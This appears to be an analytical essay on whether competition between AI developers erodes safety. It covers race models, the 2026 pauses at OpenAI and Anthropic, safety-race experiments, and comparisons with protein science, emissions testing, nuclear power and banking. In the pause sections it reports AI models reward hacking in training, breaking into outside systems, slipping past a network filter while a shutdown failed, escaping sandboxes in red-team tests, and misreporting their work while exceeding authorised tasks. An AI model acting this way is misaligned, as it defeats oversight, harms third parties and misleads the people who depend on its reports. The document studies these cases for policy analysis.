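Suppose *s* is 0.8, *I* is $10 billion and *D* is $100 billion. Each rival will deploy once AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion. But a rival that deploys expects to lose money unless AGI is worth at least $37.5 billion, and the two together expect to lose money unless it is worth at least $62.5 billion. Tan calls the range in which a rival deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region". A larger *D* widens this range because it raises the value at which deployment becomes profitable without changing the value at which the rivals deploy.

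Believing that its AGI is safer than a rival's can give a developer more reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, it would expect to save a tenth of *D*, or $10 billion, by deploying first. That equals the cost of deploying, so it would deploy however little AGI was worth.

Now suppose the law makes whoever deploys unsafe AGI pay a penalty *P*. With equal beliefs, a rival deploys only if *A* is greater than

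(*I* + (1 − *s*) × *P*) / *s*

To raise this threshold to $62.5 billion, the penalty must be $200 billion, or 2*D*. Economists would normally expect a penalty of *D* to be enough, because it covers the harm to the other party and the developer already bears its own loss. In a race, however, the developer would suffer that loss even if it held back and its rival deployed. Its own loss therefore doesn't deter it from deploying, so the penalty has to cover both losses.

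Tan accepts that no company or government could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller penalties still help. A $20 billion penalty, about the most a company can insure, raises the threshold in the example from $12.5 billion to $17.5 billion.

He also wants developers to hand over the money before they deploy, since nobody could collect it after an existential disaster. A developer would forfeit this deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. The deposit could be much smaller than his formula suggests, because the formula charges the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. In the example, if an uncertified developer were sure to lose its deposit, $40 billion would have the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing $200 billion. The scheme would then depend on the certificates being reliable.

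Sharing the prize also works in Tan's model. If the rival that did not deploy received 40 percent of AGI's value, the threshold would reach $62.5 billion without any penalty. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the profits from AGI. He expects disasters short of extinction to do little to slow a race, because they don't reduce the prize for winning.

The AI market in 2026 did not look winner-take-all. On OpenRouter, the weaker of OpenAI and Anthropic still received about a third of their combined business in late November. If AGI divided the market in the same way, the threshold in the example would be $37.5 billion, three times the winner-take-all figure. The case for a penalty as large as 2*D* therefore depends on whether AGI would let its first owner take far more of the market than any model has so far.

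## What developers did when speed and safety conflicted

Lawsuits, fines and share prices give only rough estimates of what an accident would cost a developer. Another way to judge how much a developer values safety is to look at what it gave up to be safer. Economists call this method revealed preference, and Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers. A household that pays $300 for smoke alarms must think they are worth at least $300, even if its members say otherwise.

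In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work several times, citing safety. These decisions are better evidence than the companies' general statements about safety, because the companies lost time by making them.

### What a delay reveals

Suppose a developer voluntarily delays a model by six weeks, and each week of delay costs it $100 million. Its managers must have thought the delay was worth at least $600 million.

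But a delay usually has several benefits. The $600 million might consist of $200 million in avoided accidents, $250 million in sales of a more reliable model and $150 million in goodwill from regulators and investors. Other combinations would fit just as well, so we can infer a minimum for the total from the delay, but not the size of each benefit. Managers may also have motives other than profit. If they waited because they were afraid of killing people, their choice would show that they cared about safety, but not that the market rewards it.

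A developer that releases its model after six weeks apparently thought a seventh week was worth less than $100 million, so a release gives an upper limit on how much the developer valued further delay. This reasoning works only if managers could have stopped at any point and still benefited from the work done so far. If a repair takes two weeks, half of it may be worth nothing, so a two-week pause may reflect how long the repair took more than how much the developer values safety.

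A pause can also set a developer back less than it seems to. Staff and chips can move to other work while one training run is on hold, and a developer loses little by pausing a model that was not ready anyway.

Finally, outsiders know only about the pauses that companies disclose. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed only in September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The pauses described here were all at OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers may have paused without announcing it or not paused at all.

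### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. Earlier versions defined capability levels and the protections each level required, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if the protections were not ready in time.

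Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the promise, Anthropic planned to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

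This is some of the most direct evidence for the view that competition outweighs safety, because a developer known for caution withdrew a safety commitment and named competition as a cause. The condition about a lead also resembles a result from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Models in first place on Epoch AI's index stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, so Anthropic may seldom have had a lead it would call significant.

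Still, a company that promises to pause gives up nothing until the situation the promise covers arises, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise does not show that it released any model sooner. Someone who thinks commercial interest favours safety could reply that a company with good reasons to be careful does not need a rigid rule. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment. Many also expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but do nothing that interfered much with its business. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

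Anthropic was more cautious that spring than those outsiders expected. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed that in February it had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after the model began to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and reward, for about a month because staff had been creating them faster than the company could check them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after fixing it.

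Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. That same month, it announced that it would not release Mythos to the public because of the risk to cybersecurity, Gizmodo reports.

All of this happened before the incidents that made AI safety front-page news in July, but much of it also served the business. A model that cheats in training is a worse product, and better security protects the company's most valuable property from theft. The backlog of unchecked environments also shows that Anthropic's work had moved faster than its precautions, although the company did not say it was hurrying because of its rivals.

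### The August pauses

In July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended staff access to a model designed for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. The company made much larger changes after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of hacking ability. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

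OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the computing power for that work cost $50 million a month, monitoring would add $10 million a month for as long as the monitoring continued, whereas the cost of a pause mostly ends when work restarts.

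On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier training environments. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

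Anthropic did not announce this pause until the end of August. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Its pause was probably already under way. Anthropic's silence is some evidence against the view that commercial interest favours safety, because a developer should want to advertise a pause if customers and investors reward caution. However, the company may have kept quiet because announcing a pause also reveals to customers that something has gone wrong.

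The pauses were short and partial, and both companies acted after their models had entered other people's systems. This roughly fits the view that competition outweighs safety. But both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so another incident could have been very expensive. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company worried about regulation would have good reason to do that.

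### Releasing Astra with restrictions

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the most advanced hacking functions at first and other security workers would get access later. Two days later it released Astra with these functions restricted.

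OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that it might be Critical. The delay would have been expensive, because Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Restricting a model can be much cheaper than delaying it. In an invented example, a model would earn $100 million a week, and its hacking functions account for 5 percent of that revenue and half of the accident risk. Withholding those functions would cost $5 million a week and halve the risk. Delaying the whole model would remove all of its risk to customers and the public during the delay, but would cost 20 times as much. A developer that wants to be both careful and fast will therefore look for restrictions like this that users can't get around.

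OpenAI's tests suggest that the restrictions work fairly well. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters are meant to catch some of the requests it doesn't refuse. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into systems outside its task in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the August delay probably does not explain all of it.

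OpenAI sold a model it had just given its highest danger rating, after judging for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. It also gave up some sales and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. People who stress competition can cite the decision to sell, while those who stress commercial incentives can cite the concessions. To choose between the two views, an outsider would need to know how much risk the restricted model still carried.

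### A second pause and a cancelled model

On 20 September an unreleased OpenAI model got past a weak network filter and questioned an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours more. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff handling the most serious alerts were supposed to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

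OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. Its customers' products run in separate environments, which were unaffected. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it set AI agents to attack its own defences during the pause. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet.

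OpenAI may not have fixed all of its security weaknesses. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found others in a review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The breach was minor, so the broad pause suggests that OpenAI had come to see even small failures as expensive or alarming. But the company had restarted its largest training run only 23 days before the breach, after a month spent strengthening its defences, so it may have restarted too soon.

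A week after the pause began, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

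CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but did not stay within its limits reliably enough.

This case fits the commercial argument well, because few businesses want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. It therefore offers little evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back a model that pleased its customers but was dangerous to outsiders. The company also had other products to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that it had introduced two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before.

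OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. The new model arrived days before Anthropic's stock market debut, so rivalry may have limited how long OpenAI was willing to wait.

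### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up better-protected computers for its most sensitive models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

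The earlier estimate was that each week's delay to one model costs $35 million to $154 million in profit, so a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $210 million to $920 million. If an accident would cost the company $50 billion, and avoiding one was the delay's only benefit, its managers must have expected the delay to cut the chance of an accident by at least 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The delay could cost less if Anthropic can make up some of the time later in training, or more if a rival gains a lasting advantage in those six weeks.

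Of these cases, this is the strongest evidence that developers sometimes slow down without being forced to. Anthropic acted alone, less than two weeks after OpenAI had released a stronger model. Amodei called the delays costly and argued that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

However, the company had raised $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November, so a slower start to the new year would not leave it short of cash. Its market value had also fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion. Managers may have worried that an accident would frighten investors further, though a delay could do the same. The announcement is also recent, and how much restraint it shows will depend on what happens in January. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces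 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### Before harm or after it

The table compares the main steps by what had gone wrong before each one.

| Step | Length | What had already gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments | About a month | Models had learned to cheat in training |
| OpenAI pauses some training in the summer | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
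| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | Several weeks | Its models had entered outside systems |
| OpenAI slows and restricts Astra | 27 days from warning to release | Nothing involving Astra itself |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 11 days | A model had reached an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | The model had failed internal tests |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | Nothing, according to Amodei |

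Three of the seven steps followed unauthorised access to somebody else's systems. In the other four, the company acted on tests, problems in training or its own judgement about a future model, which shows that developers sometimes act before an accident.

But three of those four came after the Hugging Face attack, when every developer had reason to be nervous. The attack could have encouraged caution by showing managers that their models were more likely to escape than they had thought, which would have raised their estimate of *p*, the risk that extra precautions could remove. It could also have raised *L*, the private loss from another accident, by drawing the attention of courts, regulators and investors. If the main effect was on *L*, caution may fade as public attention does, but if managers learned something lasting about the risk, caution should continue even through a year without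 accidents. Only the April freeze clearly came before developers had this reason to be nervous, and it had obvious benefits for Anthropic's products.

Most of the steps lasted between 11 days and about two months, and none took an existing product off the market. They show that developers will accept weeks of delay for safety, but not whether a developer would accept a year's delay or withdraw a popular model that turned out to be dangerous.

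### Calls for everyone to slow down

In August Anthropic described pacing within a company as choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the industry as rules that stop companies from undercutting one another's precautions. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had already signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for more coordination across the industry.

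Amodei made the argument himself in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay and promised to match that commitment. Others rejected the idea. CBS News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives", and that President Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails.

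A developer that would slow down under a common rule, but not alone, must expect a worse result from slowing down alone. Suppose that a month's delay would save a developer $300 million in expected accident losses. It would lose $500 million if it delayed alone, because customers would leave for its rivals, but only $100 million if everyone delayed. It would then support the rule but refuse to delay alone.

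Now suppose the developer's customers are loyal, so a month's delay costs it $500 million whatever its rivals do. If it delays alone, it still saves $300 million. But if three equally dangerous developers all delay, the shared risk falls three times as much and the developer saves $900 million. It will therefore also refuse to delay alone but support the rule, even though delaying alone would not lose it any customers. This makes support for common rules poor evidence of how much business a developer would lose by slowing down, because that support may reflect the hazard externality instead.

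The companies mainly cite competition in their explanations. Anthropic blamed it for the February change to its policy, and Amodei compared the six-week delay with the gap between leading companies. Neither said how much a company would lose by falling behind.

A developer also risks little by supporting a rule that is unlikely to pass, and some rules would burden its rivals more than itself. After expanding its own monitoring, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training. Such a law could improve safety, but it would also make competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI had already decided to fund for itself.

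In the White House Accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The agreement is voluntary, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race. The companies gave up little by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of how much they value safety.

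In November Amodei asked for much more than the Accord contains. He wants mandatory risk assessments and independent testing before companies train new frontier models or use them internally, and he wants regulators to be able to block models they consider too dangerous. He also wants limits on using AI to build more capable AI, and measures to control the pace of development. But he called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

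When Anthropic delayed for six weeks on its own, it judged the benefit to be greater than any loss of customers or competitive position it expected. Its support for common rules suggests that it would like the whole industry to slow down more than it is willing to slow down alone, but nobody has published an estimate of how much more.

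## Evidence from experiments and other industries

Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without rivals. Researchers can get closer to that comparison in laboratory experiments, where they set the rules of the race, or in industries with enough firms to compare those with many competitors and those with few.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more money in that round, whatever the rival did.

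The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each. Losers faced no risk of a setback, but a winner could suffer one and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, which was fixed for each pair.

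The table shows the average number of points one player earns if both players stick to a single kind of move. These figures follow from the rules.

| Choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| It is always unsafe, the rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| It is always safe, the rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

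When the maximum risk of a setback is 10 percent, always playing unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice between always playing safe and always playing unsafe is a stag hunt, in which each player does best to match the other. Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win, and it carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum is 90 percent. The player who makes that move would earn about 99 points on average.

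The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but players chose unsafe development 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time at 90. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the true difference is unlikely to be more than 6 or 7 percentage points in either direction.

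One reason may be that the two conditions differ less at the margin than their labels imply. In a nine-round race, one more unsafe move adds 6.7 percentage points of risk at the 60 percent maximum and 10 points at the 90 percent maximum. At the 10 percent maximum it adds only 1.1 points, and there people did play less safely, choosing unsafe development 64 percent of the time. (One caption in the paper gives this difference the wrong way round.)

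The 10 percent result is less reliable than it looks. The researchers added the 10 percent condition after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and recruited its players later. About 69 percent of those players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. When the analysis accounts for such differences and for the pairing of players, the gap is no longer statistically significant.

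### Following a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players followed their rivals. The odds that a player would play unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when a rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 70 percent.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, which would increase the same player's chance of making one from 50 to 57 percent. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (*p* = 0.113) in another. Among people who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimate is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment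 only slightly supports the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model that weak teams will take more risks.

Neither pattern proves a cause, because rivals' moves were not assigned at random and, by the middle of a race, both players' choices depend on everything that has happened between them. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played.

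The experiment also cannot show how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival. Measuring that would require a comparison group that developed alone, with the same reward for speed. The difference in unsafe play between the two groups would then indicate the effect of competition.

### Theory, people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han compared their players with a mathematical model of a population in which people copy strategies that earn more. Some members always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others open with either a safe or an unsafe move and then copy their rival's last move. If earnings strongly influence which strategies people copy, the model predicts almost universal unsafe play at a 60 percent maximum and almost none at 90 percent. The human players showed no such drop, and the model fits their behavior best when earnings have very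 little influence on which strategies spread.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race against copies of themselves. The table gives the percentage of unsafe moves in each condition.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model, strong copying of success | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People, from the second round | 64 | 56 | 56 |
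| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The experiment included seven models. Over the first five rounds, average unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5 nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Opus 5 responded sharply to risk, playing unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

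These rates depend heavily on the instructions, so they should not be read as the models' own attitudes to safety. Pham and colleagues also added a line describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Unsafe play was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on an eighth model, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

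Pham and colleagues varied the number of competitors for two of the models. GPT-5 nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

### What small stakes can show

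A setback in the human experiment cost a player about £2.40 in an average race. Participants received £2 for taking part, and bonuses could not exceed £5. An executive who risks a company, a career or other people's lives may behave very differently, and usually has lawyers, colleagues and a board to consult. The game also has no customers who prefer a safe product. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, so the game leaves out the hazard externality.

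The main limitation is that the experimenters chose both the prize and how much faster unsafe play was, and larger stakes would not change that.

Small games are more useful for studying how people respond to one another. If players copy a rival's unsafe moves even when it costs them money, one careless company could lower standards further than a model of perfectly calculating firms would predict. Researchers could also test remedies cheaply, for instance by offering players a binding promise to play safe and counting how many sign it.

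### Scientists who race to publish

Studies of real industries examine the payoffs people actually face instead of invented ones. Each study below addresses a question where two plausible mechanisms would have opposite effects, as in Simon's proverbs and Elster's examples.

The evidence closest to a technology race comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Economists have long argued that such rewards encourage effort and bring discoveries sooner, though scientists have long complained that they also encourage hasty work.

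Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested the complaint using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

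High-potential projects were 4 percentage points more likely than low-potential ones to be in a race with another team, an increase of 60 percent. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years. The results were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure would fall at about the 24th percentile of low-potential ones.

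Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins had lower-quality structures because they were harder to solve. Allowing for the size and complexity of each structure reduced the quality gap by only about 10 percent. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map many proteins for general use. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, and cared less about being first. The quality of their structures fell less as potential rose, and they spent slightly longer on high-potential structures. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who were told to imagine more competition expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

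Together these tests make a good case that rivalry caused much of the decline, but it is less clear how much rivalry was needed. The chance of an actual race rose only from about 7 to 11 percent, too small a change to explain a drop of 0.7 standard deviations unless scientists also hurried when they had no rival. Because they work in secret, they may often have feared competitors who did not exist. Frontier developers also struggle to judge how far along a rival's unreleased model is.

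People can evidently cut corners in a race even when the losers still get much of the reward. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that the winners of these races received more attention, but that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish.

Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, which cost more than doing the work carefully the first time would have. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work, at about $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

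### Garages that compete for motorists

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. Competition normally gives customers better service, and for many of these customers the best service is a pass, even if the car should fail.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. A garage that failed a car could earn money from the repairs, which gave it some reason to be strict. But drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth thousands of dollars a year.

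Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.089 points after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Since 93 percent of cars passed, about 7,000 out of 100,000 would fail, and one more competitor would turn 89 of those failures, or roughly one in 80, into passes.

Several details suggest that competition caused the leniency. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition had the largest effect on cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages. It also increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones.

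Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. If the rate in New York was similar, one extra competitor explained only a small part of the cheating. Even a garage with no close competitor had to please its customers, who could go to one further away. So although competition increased cheating, merging two garages would have done little for air quality.

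Carmakers faced a similar temptation, and Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected laboratory emissions tests and changed how the cars behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating where competition was fiercer. The research compared cars' actual emissions with two measures of competition, the manufacturer's market share and the number of similar cars on sale.

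### Where competition did not reduce safety

Competitive pressure does not always make an industry less safe. Around 2000, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold power in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety, while supporters expected them to run the plants better, partly because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. It found that safety did not get worse and improved on several measures, while the plants produced more electricity.

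Her measures have to cover fairly common events, such as unplanned shutdowns. No American reactor in either group melted down, so the comparison provides almost no direct evidence about the worst accidents.

Software companies also face opposing incentives when someone finds a security flaw in their products. Fixing it takes engineers away from new features, and a company may make customers wait if they cannot easily leave. But the company looks careless if a competitor fixes the same flaw first. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman and colleagues compared flaws that affected different numbers of companies. Companies released fixes sooner when more competitors shared the flaw, so in this case competition pushed them to make their products safer.

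Banking has the largest body of evidence. One theory is that competition reduces a bank's future profits, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Another is that competition lowers interest rates on loans, so fewer borrowers default. Zigraiova and Havranek, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2016), combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship between competition and stability on average. That could mean that neither mechanism matters much, or that both do and they roughly cancel out. An average near zero would also hide any countries or periods in which one mechanism was clearly stronger.

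### What separates the cases

The table lists four features that may explain why the results differ. The entries are judgements, and five industries are too few to test which feature matters most.

| Case | What customers can see | Who bears most of the harm | Reward for being first | Outside inspection | Effect of competition on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Published quality scores | Later researchers | Large, but losers can still publish | Journal reviewers | Less care |
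| Emissions tests | The result, and they want a pass | The public | None | Government audits of garages | Slightly less care |
| Nuclear reactors | Little | The owner and the public | None | Strict government oversight | No decline found |
| Security fixes | Whether a fix is available | The software's users | Some | Very little | Faster fixes |
| Banks | Little | Owners, depositors and taxpayers | Usually small | Government supervision | Little on average |
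| Frontier AI | Reliability, but few rare dangers | Depends on the accident | Disputed | Mostly voluntary in the US | Not measured |

Competition's safety depends on whether customers reward the kind of care that prevents harm, so making quality visible is not enough. Protein structures have better public quality scores than almost any AI model, yet scientists still rushed because the rewards went mainly to those who finished first. With garages, visibility itself was the problem, because motorists could see exactly what a garage had done for them.

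Customers want reliable AI, just as they want security fixes. Safeguards against misuse are more like emissions tests, because they protect other people and sometimes inconvenience the customer. Anthropic has advertised fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, much as a garage might become known for lenient emissions tests.

That comparison exaggerates the conflict in one respect. A garage can please the owner of a dirty car only by letting the car pollute. Most people whom an AI model refuses have legitimate requests, and a developer can please them with a more accurate filter that still blocks dangerous requests. Competition could encourage that work. It becomes harmful when a developer reduces refusals by loosening the filter instead, and customers may not be able to tell the difference.

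### Who pays, and whether being first matters

Garages bore almost none of the harm from the pollution they allowed, but a reactor's owner could lose an asset worth billions of dollars, and even a minor fault could stop the owner from selling power. An AI developer is more like the reactor's owner when its agent deletes a customer's files, and more like the garage when its model helps a stranger commit fraud.

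None of these industries faces a risk comparable to a catastrophe that would hurt every competitor at once. Banking comes nearest, because one bank's failure can spread to others, but governments can rescue banks and economies recover. The industry studies therefore cannot test the argument that developers will race even at an expected loss.

Only the protein study involves a race in which finishing first brings most of the credit. Nuclear operators sell electricity continuously and gain nothing by finishing a project a week before another operator. Hausman's result is good evidence that profit-seeking owners can run dangerous machinery carefully, but it has little bearing on racing pressure. It would be more relevant to a future AI market in which developers no longer competed over new capabilities and mainly sold reliable service.

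The reward for being first in the 2026 AI market lies somewhere between the rewards in science and electricity. No release gave its developer a lasting advantage, though some developers may expect a future lead to be decisive. Hill and Stein's results suggest that even a moderate advantage for the winner can reduce quality.

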